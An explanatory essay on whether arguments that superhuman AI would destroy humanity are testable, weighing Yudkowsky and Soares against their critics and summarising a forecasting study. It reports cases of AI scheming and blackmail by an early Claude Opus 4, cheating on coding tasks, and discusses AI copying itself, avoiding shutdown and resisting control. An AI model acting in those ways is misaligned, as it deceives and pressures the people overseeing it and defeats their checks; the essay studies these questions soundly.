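In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI systems trained by methods like today's would develop goals very different from ours, and would kill everyone in pursuit of those goals if they became more powerful than humanity. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that this argument is closer to theology than to science. They founded the AI company Mechanize, so they have an interest in the answer, but their request is reasonable. They want a theory that makes testable predictions about earlier, weaker systems, and do not demand to see a hostile superintelligence first.

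The investor Marc Andreessen makes a broader charge. According to *Why They Disagree* (2025), he argues that claims without testable hypotheses are religious speculation. He also argues that the warnings about AI are contradictory, because they describe AI that could destroy the world and yet be derailed by a bug. But if the contradiction were real, it would refute the warnings, so they would not be beyond testing. It is also not contradictory to suppose that an AI could be very good at pursuing a goal its makers never intended. And a claim that can't be decisively tested yet is in the same position as Halley's claim about the comet was in 1710.

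In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of bad behaviour as evidence of "alien drives". These include scheming and blackmail by an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, cheating on coding tasks, and antisemitic outbursts by xAI's Grok. Barnett and colleagues answer that all six are human failings, citing Hitler as an example. The word "alien" is so vague that both sides can fit the list to their theories, so the list gives little reason to prefer one theory over the other.

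Yudkowsky and Soares do not count everyday helpfulness as evidence against their theory. An AI that wants to help and an AI whose strange goals happen to coincide with helping would act alike in ordinary use, so the likelihood ratio is about 1. Barnett and colleagues reply that a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody believes this without specific evidence. Both arguments are sound, but the second is about how probable the theory was to begin with.

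Yudkowsky and Soares say that the way to tell the two AIs apart is to look at unusual, high-pressure situations. If bad behaviour there supports their theory, good behaviour in the same tests must count against it. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent, thinks there is one chance in four that testers will find a certain alarming behaviour, and would then raise the figure to 50 per cent. If the testers find nothing, that person has to drop to 10 per cent, because

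0.25 × 50 + 0.75 × 10 = 20.

Anyone who would raise the figure after a bad result but not lower it after a good one is not testing the theory. The website also warns that lessons from current models may not carry over to superintelligence. If they don't, the six cases are weaker evidence too.

S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, points out that no existing model could take over or survive without people, so a hostile one would have gained nothing by trying. This is a good reason not to be reassured by the absence of attempts. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle stage in which AI can resist control in some circumstances but people can still find and correct the problems. That expectation needs testing as much as the warnings do.

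*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an attempt in 2023 to find out what would change people's minds. Eleven sceptics, most of them forecasters with excellent records, spent eight weeks debating 11 people worried about AI. At the end, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12 per cent among the sceptics and 20 per cent among the worried group.

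The sceptics said they would worry more if testers found by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down, and the worried group said they would worry less if testers did not. But Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to one of the best questions of this kind to narrow the gap between the groups by only about one percentage point out of 20. The groups were much closer about the next thousand years. They put the chance that AI would do severe harm in that time at 30 and 40 per cent, counting large falls in population or well-being as well as extinction. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how soon the harm would come.
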